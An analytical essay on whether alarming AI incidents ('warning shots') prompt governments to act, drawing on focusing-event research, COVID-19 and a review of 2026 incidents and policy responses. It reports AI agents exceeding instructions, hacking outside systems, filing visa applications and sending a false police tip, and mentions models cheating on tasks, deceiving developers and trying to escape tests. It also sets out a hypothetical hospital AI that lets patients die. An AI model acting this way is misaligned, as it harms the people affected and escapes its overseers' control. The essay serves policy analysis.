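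Political scientists have studied a similar claim since the 1980s. John Kingdon interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy and described three largely independent streams: problems, possible solutions, and politics. Policy changes when an advocate joins the streams during a short "window", which a sudden disaster can open. Kingdon called such disasters focusing events, a term he also used for symbols that catch on and for policymakers' personal experiences.

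Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the term "focusing event" to make it measurable. His *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of future harm, concentrated in a place or community, and known to officials and the public at nearly the same time. He added "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. Researchers identify the event by its features and then see what happens, for instance over the next two years. If AI warning shots were defined this way, researchers could find that one had no effect.

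Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. This supports the idea that AI warning shots would be noticed, but it is little evidence that they would move governments to act. Birkland (2019), in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, stresses that an event may produce no policy change, or no change at all. In Kingdon's phrase, events need an accompaniment, meaning ideas and political support that already existed.

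The 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* is the best case for the claim. It ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. The cause was obvious, the pictures of oiled animals in the Alaskan wilderness were shocking, and environmental groups were ready to press their case.

Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks started work more than a year later and reported in 2004. Even in aviation, where the obvious failures were passenger screening and cockpit doors, the attacks revived a wide range of older proposals, including better bomb detectors and tighter control of airport staff. So a shock can produce strong action that reflects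 the proposals already available rather than an understanding of what went wrong. After an AI incident, companies and armed forces will have proposals ready too.

Two other cases went worse for reformers. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and underfunded schools. Congress acted on harsher penalties and money for school security, both of which it could legislate. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the industry argued that its back-up systems had worked, because the reactor had only partly melted and apparently nobody had died. Public and official support for American nuclear power had already collapsed by about 1974, though people often credit the accident with ending its growth. An AI company whose safeguards had stopped an incident halfway could make nearly the same argument as the nuclear industry.

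Birkland once assumed that an event would make its causes clear and so narrow the debate. He withdrew this assumption in the 2019 paper because a large event can become a symbol to which each side attaches its own meaning. He also suggests that clarity can hinder reform, because opponents who see exactly what they would lose may resist harder.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, lists conditions that make events more influential: suddenness, severity, the way people frame the problem, and the institutions responsible for it. It also cites research which finds that single events seldom open a window for policy change and that experience usually has to accumulate. If that holds for AI, a series of incidents matters more than one dramatic accident, provided people see them as a series.

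### The lesson of COVID-19

Soares based his case on the pandemic. In early 2021 he had advised people working on AI risk to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. His main example was gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Some scientists suspected that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic, and others strongly disagreed.

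Soares thought that banning such research should have been much easier than restricting AI. Few people do it, it depends largely on public money, and it supports no big industry, while companies have enormous commercial reasons to build AI quickly. The argument that AI is dangerous is also more abstract. If a disaster that killed millions did not lead to a ban on a small field of risky research, he saw no reason to expect that a smaller AI accident would stop a large and profitable industry.

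Some respondents questioned whether the pandemic tested the claim. Fabian Schimpf noted that the official account traced the virus to animals, in which case the pandemic was not a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which protects against natural viruses too. He added that an AI incident will require a bigger leap, from the failure of a limited system to the danger of a far more capable one.

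Political scientists disagree about whether the pandemic was a focusing event, much as scholars of deterrence disagreed about how to classify the Berlin blockade. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 drew far more attention from Congress and the *New York Times* than SARS, Ebola or swine flu had. But they argue that it only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and officials knew of it before the public did. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats it as a prime example of a massive global focusing event. This matters for AI because defenders of the warning-shot claim can dismiss the pandemic as the wrong kind of event only if they expect AI incidents to be sudden and local.

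Congress's response to COVID-19 supports Soares on one point. DeLeo and colleagues examined the eleven COVID-19 laws passed between March and August 2020. The laws paid for relief, testing and treatment, and made existing programmes more flexible, but none tried to prevent a similar crisis. DeLeo and colleagues wrote during the pandemic, so they could not rule out that Congress would learn from it later.

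Other critics accepted the case but thought Soares had drawn too much from it. Kokotajlo said that it was only one example, and that a government can be incompetent at one task and competent at another that seems harder. He and other commenters suggested several examples of competence:

- Governments and companies repaired computers before 2000 so that they would not misread the new year's date (the Y2K problem).
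- Countries agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- Major powers banned chemical weapons and destroyed most of their stocks.
- Few states have acquired nuclear weapons, although many had reason to want them.

The examples are better evidence that governments can act on a threat than that warning shots would make them act. Governments spent large sums on Y2K before any disaster had occurred, so they do not always need one to act. One commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. CFCs had good substitutes and chemical weapons were of limited use in modern war, but many people want AI. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop their spread and could put pressure on smaller states. Two governments might do the same for AI if they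 were equally afraid of it.

Critics of Soares also often cite the September 11 attacks as a counterexample. The attacks show that a government can act quickly and on a large scale after a shock. But the example supports these critics only if they also accept what the American government did with its freedom to act, including the war in Iraq.

One commenter asked how much effort campaigners had put into banning gain-of-function research, since Soares mentioned "valiant effort" without describing it. This is the familiar defence that nobody really tried the strategy, and it has some force here because Soares was drawing conclusions about what advocacy can achieve. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that neglecting so obvious a target would itself be a bad sign for the campaigners' work on AI. He also pointed out that the US government had stopped funding the research in 2014, after an uproar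 in 2011, and later let the moratorium lapse. The government had therefore acted without a pandemic to prompt it, while a 2021 Senate bill for a permanent and wider ban stalled after COVID-19.

Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, both AI safety researchers, objected that they expected a warning shot to work by persuading AI companies to do more safety work, not by moving governments. If they are right, the pandemic is little evidence about their hopes. But they have also replaced the claim about state action with one about companies, and a company's response would not show that governments can be moved.

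The pandemic counts heavily against the strong version. It killed millions and drew worldwide attention, yet no international ban on the risky research followed. It counts much less against the weak version, because the link between the pandemic and the research remained in dispute. The causes of AI incidents may be just as hard to establish, which is a problem for anyone relying on them to move governments.

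### Events do not explain themselves

Soares returned to the question in 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they say warning shots may come but are unlikely to be clear. They think an AI system clever enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a warning shot would have to come from a much weaker system. People could then reasonably deny that it showed anything about stronger ones.

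Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, which AI companies might treat as a reason to speed up rather than stop. The companies might say that the real danger was bad people, and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. Or they might say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the terrorist's tricks, so they should make their models more intelligent.

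They also think that people get used to bad news. AI models have already cheated on programming tasks, deceived their developers in experiments and tried to escape from test environments, and the public responded with what they call "a collective shrug". When later models try a little harder, it will no longer be news. They note that by August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though there was almost no international coordination. If that change lasts, defenders of the warning-shot claim can say that the pandemic's effect was delayed, but they would then have to accept a delay of about five years, which might be too long for AI.

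Soares and Yudkowsky allow that warning shots could be useful. They suggest that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but somebody in government would have to want the ban beforehand. In the same way, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks.

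One campaigner for a pause in AI development gives the most concrete version of the argument about preparation. In her example, an AI system that runs hospital equipment lets several thousand intensive-care patients die because it judges that this will reduce cost and suffering. The hospitals report the deaths one at a time. The first explanations are a power cut and a faulty software update, and one family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have stopped following the story, and some of those still following it want to discuss whether the patients should have been on life support. In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. She therefore wants campaigners to try to persuade people just as they would if no warning were coming.

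Her advice is sensible, but the argument can easily be used to excuse any outcome, since a new law after an incident can be credited to campaigners' preparation and the lack of one blamed on too little preparation. Testing the claim requires measuring preparation before the incident, for example by surveying how many legislators regard loss of control as a serious risk. The claim would then predict that, after the same incident, countries with more such legislators do more. A roughly similar comparison is possible for nuclear power. The Fukushima accident of 2011 reopened the debate in several countries, and Birkland notes that they drew different conclusions from it. That fits the view that earlier opinions shape the response, though the countries also differ in many other ways.

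*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions how a warning shot can translate into useful changes and what emergency plans governments and AI companies should have. For the first question, it proposes historical case studies of similar events and the reactions to them. Both questions concern the last two links of the chain, which people can work on before a warning shot occurs.

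### Demonstrations

A capability demonstration is a display arranged to change beliefs, such as letting a minister watch an AI system break into a copy of a government network. The same research agenda includes the question of how to set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. Demonstrations avoid some of the weaknesses of accidents but have others of their own.

A demonstration doesn't have to hurt anyone, and its organisers choose the date, so they can have a draft law ready. They know exactly what the system did, which removes most of the confusion in the hospital example. If a sceptic objects that the instructions pushed the system towards the attack, the organisers can change the instructions and run the demonstration again, as physicists would with a disputed experiment.

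There is also weak evidence that tests would persuade sceptics more than accidents would. Tetlock and others brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise it to 0.25 per cent if a series of AI incidents had killed 100,000 people or done more than $10 billion of damage, and to 1 per cent if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics may have mispredicted their own reactions, and a chance of 1 per cent might not lead a sceptical official to support drastic measures. But the finding would at least be a reason to spend money on tests.

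Research on focusing events gives little support to the claim that demonstrations would move governments. Birkland limits focusing events to those outside the main participants' control, and he excludes events that one side plans for advantage, such as a protest rally. A staged AI demonstration is planned in that way. Kingdon's definition is broader and could include a demonstration, because it covers policymakers' personal experiences and symbols that catch on. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. He thought it caught on because people were already worried about costs. By analogy, a demonstration would reinforce a concern that officials already have and would seldom create one.

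Viewers can also attribute a demonstration's result to its set-up. Showing that a system can do something does not show that it would do it unprompted, and bad behaviour in a laboratory may show only that the researchers built a situation that invited it. Soares and Yudkowsky list the usual replies to existing experiments, which are that the behaviour was rare, the scenario was contrived, or the model may only have been playing a role. Some of these replies are correct in particular cases. Organisers who leave out failed attempts or overstate what a demonstration means give officials a good reason to discount the next one. A successful demonstration of hacking ability may also interest a defence ministry for the wrong reasons, as Cannell's example of the atomic bomb suggests.

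One proposal is for the organisers of a demonstration to describe it beforehand to the people they want to convince, and ask whether those people would agree that something had to be done if the system behaved as expected. The organisers would design different demonstrations for politicians, military officers and the public. An official who doubts that a laboratory scenario is realistic would have to say so while the organisers can still change it, rather than after seeing an unwelcome result.

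This would protect the link about attribution and part of the one about belief, but it would do less for the rest of the chain. An official who agrees only that "something" must be done can still choose something trivial, so the organisers should ask for a particular step, such as supporting a named bill or ordering an inspection. The official may also lose office, or find that colleagues who made no such promise disagree.

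Some people will set the standard too high. One researcher said he would change his mind only if an AI system took control of a data centre, by which time it would probably be too late to act. Getting an answer like that before a demonstration is still useful, because the organisers then know not to focus on him.

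## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026, and how each side reads it

When Soares and his critics argued about warning shots in 2022, they had to reason from pandemics, oil spills and the Y2K problem. During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into outside computer systems on several occasions, and the companies that built them admitted it. Governments' responses up to early December 2026 are the closest thing so far to a direct test of the claim that such incidents prompt them to act.

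People already disagree about the result. To compare their readings, one needs the record first, including what officials had started before the incidents happened.

### The incidents and the announcements

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies had disclosed more cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

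Some later disclosures concerned smaller events. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that officials processed none of them and that the department's systems were unharmed. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

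Counts of the incidents differ widely, and they cover different things, from a serious break-in to any action that nobody asked for. ITWeb, a technology news site, reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, and that OpenAI alone had disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay on how governments were reacting, wrote at the end of September that companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Some research on focusing events suggests that governments respond more to an accumulation of events than to a single one, and anyone who relies on that finding has to say which count they mean.

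In late November a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI tools, though the authorities did not yet know who they were, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This looks like misuse by people, so it is not a warning shot for those who define one as requiring misalignment. Unlike the visa applications, though, it disrupted public services.

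Companies also announced what their new models could do. Anthropic released its Fable and Mythos models in June. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to get that rating, and said Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. These announcements resemble the capability demonstrations that campaigners propose, but the companies were describing their own products and had a commercial interest in impressing people.

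### What had begun before the July breach

The most forceful government action in this record came before the Hugging Face breach. Prior's *Anthropic Pulls Flagship AI Models After White House Intervention* (2026) reports that in mid-June the Trump administration, citing national security, made Anthropic take its most powerful models offline days after their release. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (1 July 2026) reports that the administration lifted the restriction within weeks.

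The leading bill in Congress is also older than the breach. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the act would require AI developers to report incidents, accept independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Someone who first saw the bill in September could easily mistake it for a reaction to the summer's events.

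Other measures followed their own timetables:

- Illinois's governor signed an AI law, SB 315, ten days before the public learned of the breach.
- The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, had already fixed August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose models.
- British ministers had introduced their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025.
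- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, but the New York Post reported that the work had been going on for months. It may have started before July or soon after.

The July breach cannot have caused measures that officials had already begun, though it may have sped some of them up. To show that it did, a believer would need to know how fast they were moving before the breach. For example, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but the dates they joined would be better evidence than the total.

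### The United States from September to December

President Trump's public position hardly changed. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (15 September 2026) found no consensus among lawmakers and a president still opposed to regulation. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and consists mainly of promises, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but it leaves room for later regulation.

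Parts of the executive branch then went further than the accord:

- On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI in general.) The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.
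- In mid-October the Force started work and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
- In October the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about incidents and safeguards. The source who described the subpoenas to Axios said that the agency was looking for breaches of consumer protection law.

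It is unclear whether American companies now have to report incidents. The Force told Axios that reporting was a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News notes that nobody said how officials would monitor compliance or what penalties they might impose. In an interview on 17 October, Clayton cited the visa applications to explain why the Force was *considering* mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A believer who lists mandatory reporting among the results of 2026 is so far relying on the Force's statement rather than on a rule.

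Members of Congress made many proposals. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for a law making technology companies liable when their agents attack someone, a position at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. More than two dozen House members from both parties founded an AI safety caucus. It plans to act as a rapid-response body after incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But as of 4 December, lawmakers had no clear agreement on what a final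 law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

State officials used the powers they already had. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents and joined more than 20 colleagues in urging Congress to regulate. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

### Britain and China

Burnham made the clearest change of course by any head of government. He became prime minister in July, and commentators thought that AI was a marginal subject for him then. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He proposed four principles, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

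1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines at its November summit. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the budget added £500 million for testing advanced models and for cyber defence. None of these measures yet limits what an AI company may build.

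The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows how ministers can attach an existing proposal to a new problem, as Kingdon would expect. The bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After the attack on the DWP, ministers promised to pass it. It apparently did not cover the DWP, so they also had to promise a review of whether it should cover government services.

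In China, AI "warning shots" turned the leadership's attention towards national security risks, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). This shift in attention could lead to caution or to a faster race.

### Six readings of the same months

Commentators draw at least six conclusions from this record. The original claim is that an alarming incident leads governments to act decisively. For each conclusion, the table lists the assumption it changes in that claim and something else that should be true if the conclusion is right. The last column answers the first of the three questions drawn from Lakatos. The answers to the other two, about timing and action, vary from person to person.

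| Reading | Assumption changed | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| It worked | What counts as action: new talks, committees and money are enough | Officials now do things they had refused to do before the incidents |
| The incidents were too small | How severe an incident has to be | Governments do more after larger incidents than after smaller ones |
| The response is slow but coming | How long governments take | Binding rules follow by some stated date |
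| Companies moved and governments did not | Who acts | Companies keep their new limits even when rivals do not |
| People misdescribed the events | What the incidents revealed | Officials who accept different descriptions want different laws |
| The response is inadequate, so the sceptics were right | How strong a response must be to count | No binding limits follow later incidents either |

### "It worked"

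Burnham is the best example for people who think the incidents worked. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough, writing in UnHerd, as saying that it took the attack on the DWP and a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Ough gave him some credit for changing his view but thought the delay reflected poorly on him.

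Burnham's own account, in the session transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), is less simple. He said the change had come from the institute, other leaders and talks with AI companies, some of which told him that governments needed to intervene. He did say that more AI-assisted attacks had reached the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. But he quoted at length only from the institute's letter, and the passages he read out do not describe an accident. The letter's main argument is that companies now use AI to build their next models, so "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

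The case for relying on warning shots assumes that arguments alone will not persuade governments. If an expert letter did much to persuade Burnham, his response is partly evidence that arguments can. The attack on the DWP did not start the process, since he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. It may have decided the timing and tone of his statement, but that is a smaller effect than the strong version of the claim about warning shots predicts.

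Believers also need to explain why the same summer had so little effect on Trump, although the companies responsible were American. They could answer that Britain was better prepared. Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and its staff could brief a prime minister directly. The Associated Press puts the budget of the American equivalent at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure. This explanation does well on the three questions. Campaigners had said before 2026 that warnings work only on people who are ready for them, and anyone who accepts the explanation should fund such institutes elsewhere. But the two leaders differ in many other ways, including their views on regulation, and two countries are too few to show whether preparation or politics explains the different responses.

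Saying "it worked" still requires a lower standard than the original claim, which was that states would act in ways that greatly reduce the danger. A compact that governments might sign in November 2027 is only a plan for such action. People who say "it worked" should therefore say what the compact must contain for them to keep that view.

### The incidents were too small

Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the agents' hacking "early warning shots" at a summit in Dublin. He added that "systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major", according to The Indian Express (2026). He thought they could become major over the next couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems.

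Hassabis was making a forecast, not excusing governments, and he proposed an international body to certify systems in proportion to their risks. But others can use his remark to explain a weak response by saying that nothing bad enough has happened yet. If they are right, governments should have reacted more strongly to the larger incidents of 2026 than to the smaller ones.

The record does not clearly show that larger incidents drew stronger responses. The June restriction on Anthropic, the strongest measure, followed concerns about what the models could do, not any reported harm. Clayton said that, in a case that included unfinished visa forms, his office "immediately" told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. But the attack on the DWP disrupted services and came just before a prime minister changed course. These are only a few cases, and officials may have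 reacted for reasons unrelated to size.

People who say that no incident so far was big enough should also say, before the next one happens, how many deaths or how much financial loss would be enough. The sceptics about AI risk whom Tetlock and his colleagues questioned expected even 100,000 deaths to change their estimates very little. If officials think like them, there may be few incidents large enough to move a government but small enough to recover from. People who accept this explanation should then put less effort into preparing for incidents and more into persuading officials by other means. If they simply wait for a larger accident, they make the same mistake as the embargo's planners who said that pressure was working beneath the surface.

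### The response is slow but coming

Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier. She said the public had become more engaged, states were passing laws aggressively, and there was "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, a group campaigning for a halt to the most advanced AI development. He thinks even supporters of unrestricted development know their position is untenable, and that "once that position really breaks, I think it's going to break dramatically".

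Five months is a short time for legislation. The Oil Pollution Act came more than a year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. How much the delay should lower a believer's confidence depends on how soon they expected action. Suppose a believer in the strong version gives decisive action a 90 per cent chance within two years of an incident but only a 20 per cent chance within the first five months, while a rival who thinks incidents make no difference gives it 2 per cent a year. The inaction so far then lowers the odds on the strong version, relative to the rival view, by only about a fifth. If nothing decisive has happened by July 2028, the odds will have fallen about tenfold. A believer who expected a 60 per cent chance of action by December 2026 should already have cut the odds by 60 per cent. Few people recorded such numbers in July, so believers can now easily claim that they always expected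 a long wait.

Purser's version can be proved wrong, because the next Congress sits only from January 2027 to January 2029. The obvious obstacle is a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, unless Trump changes his mind or the Force recommends something that he will sign. Aroneanu's version is harder to test. If the change will be sudden, quiet months are not evidence against it, so he would need to add a date.

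If a law does pass, believers will have to show that the incidents produced it, and there are several rival causes:

- The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill, according to sources whom Semafor interviewed. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays their account.
- The chief executive of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, admitted in November to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The scandal increased support for stricter controls on exports of AI chips.
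- Many voters dislike data centres. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters put great weight on AI and data centres when choosing a candidate, but the question combined the two, so it does not separate the fear of losing control of AI from anger about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres.

A law's content would help show which of these causes led to it. Alarm about rogue agents should produce rules on incident reporting, liability or shutting systems down. The Nvidia scandal should produce export controls, and anger about data centres should produce rules on energy costs. Crowell & Moring thought Congress might pass export controls before its new members arrived. If the next big AI law is about chips, supporters of the warning-shot claim should not count it as evidence.

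The reworked FRONTIER Act may offer a cleaner comparison, because the original text predates the breach. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is preparing a new version that would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new ones. The summer's events plausibly led to the additions on incident reporting. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may have to proceed without him. If the additions on incident reporting lead him to leave the bill, the incidents may have made it stronger but less likely to pass.

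### Companies moved and governments did not

Parekh wrote that governments had responded mostly by "debating, drafting and waiting", and that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. OpenAI also delayed the launch of its newest model in September over safety concerns. In late November or soon after, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

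Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger can claim some credit here, since they told Soares in 2022 that they expected companies to respond. Their view also implies that safety researchers should prepare proposals for company managers more than for government ministers.

Amodei's explanation weakens the evidence a little. He said the six-week delay was proactive and not a response to a particular safety or security risk. He had also been calling for a slowdown since September, and companies may delay a model for commercial or technical reasons. The better test is whether the limits last. If companies relax them once a rival moves ahead, the change this reading describes will have been only a pause. Amodei himself wants governments to make testing mandatory, which suggests he thinks voluntary steps are not enough. During the session with Burnham, the MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted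 much of the evidence that an evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Even if it is correct, it does not rescue the claim about governments. A campaign that needs binding rules cannot count a company's delay as success, although the delay may give legislators more time.

### People misdescribed the events

If Heidy Khlaaf was right to object to the word "rogue", the July breach revealed careless engineering, and officials who conclude from it that humans are losing control of machines are mistaken.

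Clayton takes a similar position for different reasons. He doesn't think an agent's autonomy absolves the company behind it. "If your product does that, you are responsible", he said of systems that hack websites. Many of the American responses also treat an agent much like a defective product. The FTC and the state attorneys general are using consumer protection law, and Hawley wants liability for damage. These measures may well make companies more careful, but they do little about the danger Soares had in mind, that a far more capable system would leave nobody able to sue.

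Sanders accepts the other description, and he wants to ban superintelligence. So the prediction in the table holds for these politicians at least, but that could be only because people choose descriptions to suit laws they already favoured. Sanders and Hawley would be better evidence if either had changed his proposals after learning more about the cause of the July breach.

Some critics call the warnings misleading. *ஏஐ மனிதக் கட்டுப்பாட்டை மீறினால் பேரழிவு ஏற்படும்*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Tamil Murasu, mentions critics in Silicon Valley who think AI leaders make frightening predictions to advertise their products. Others suspect large companies of wanting rules that would help them dominate their competitors. Both suspicions can be checked. A company that only wanted publicity would probably not accept long delays, and one that wanted to hold back rivals should favour rules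 that burden small firms more than itself. Amodei's request for assessments that cover models used inside the major laboratories fits the second suspicion badly, since it would burden his own company.

### The response is inadequate, so the sceptics were right

Many people share this reading. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the research firm World Wide Worx, compared self-policing to "the proverbial wolf guarding the henhouse" and said only penalties such as prison would work. Parekh quotes Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who told the New York Times that "there are no adults in this room". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, thinks governments have become more aware but have achieved nothing yet.

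The record so far fits Soares's doubt that warning shots would change much. Nearly five months after the breach, Congress had agreed on no law. But this is weak support for him, because many people who believe in warning shots would also have expected no law in five months. If a sceptic gave inaction a 99 per cent chance and a patient believer gave it 80 per cent, the outcome should shift opinion only slightly towards the sceptic.

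Sceptics also have to explain why a government that opposed regulation made a company withdraw its best models within days of their release. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, reported that the restrictions surprised both analysts and technology experts. Tallinn, otherwise gloomy about governments, called the administration's move to stop the release of an advanced Anthropic model a step in the right direction. If the sceptics' view included the claim that governments will not act forcefully against a powerful AI company, the events of June are evidence against it.

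They can reply that the restriction did not last, which is true. They can also raise the possibility in Combs's title, that officials wanted to punish Anthropic and used national security as a pretext. This changes an assumption about motive, and the two motives imply different behavior. If officials were worried about cyberattacks, we would expect them to have treated a comparable model from another company the same way, and to have lifted the restriction when somebody reduced the risk. If they wanted to punish Anthropic, we would expect them to have left its rivals alone and relented when the quarrel ended. Records of why the administration changed its mind by 1 July would help decide between these accounts. Astra is an obvious comparison, though OpenAI had put its own safeguards on that model, which gave officials less reason to step in.

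Soares's claim is also hard to test because "much" is vague. Sceptics can call the Force's recommendations weak if they are voluntary, and rushed or misdirected if they are binding. Sceptics who want the next two years to test their view should name a result that would prove it wrong. One candidate is that a law gives officials the power to stop a dangerous model, and they use it against a company in good standing with the president. Believers could accept the same test, since if this hasn't happened by January 2029, that would count against "slow but coming".

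The sceptics differ on the second and third questions. Soares published his doubts four years before the breach, while some commentators said after it that they had never expected anything better. Soares and Yudkowsky also draw a practical conclusion, that politicians must want a ban before an incident gives them the chance to pass it. Sceptics who conclude only that governments are hopeless don't suggest that anyone act differently.

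### A forecast from 2022

One commenter on Soares's post did put a number on a related prediction, citing their own prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The market gave a 7 per cent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI capabilities researchers start taking the risk more seriously by 2028.

The question concerns researchers, so it bears on the view that companies would move and not on the claim about governments. The 7 per cent was the chance that a prominent event would happen and that researchers would react to it. Lifland gave a warning shot a 75 per cent chance. If the traders had agreed, their price would imply only about a 9 per cent chance of a reaction after a warning shot. A prominent event has now happened, so those traders, if they have learned nothing else, should have raised their estimate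 only from 7 to 9 per cent. Any larger increase would need evidence about how researchers reacted.

There is some such evidence. Coxon resigned over fears that AI would get out of control, and Engadget mentions calls for government intervention from AI companies' employees as well as their executives. But some people were worried before the incidents. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". A judge might settle the market as a yes if public statements by well-known people count, but as a no if it requires a change among ordinary researchers.

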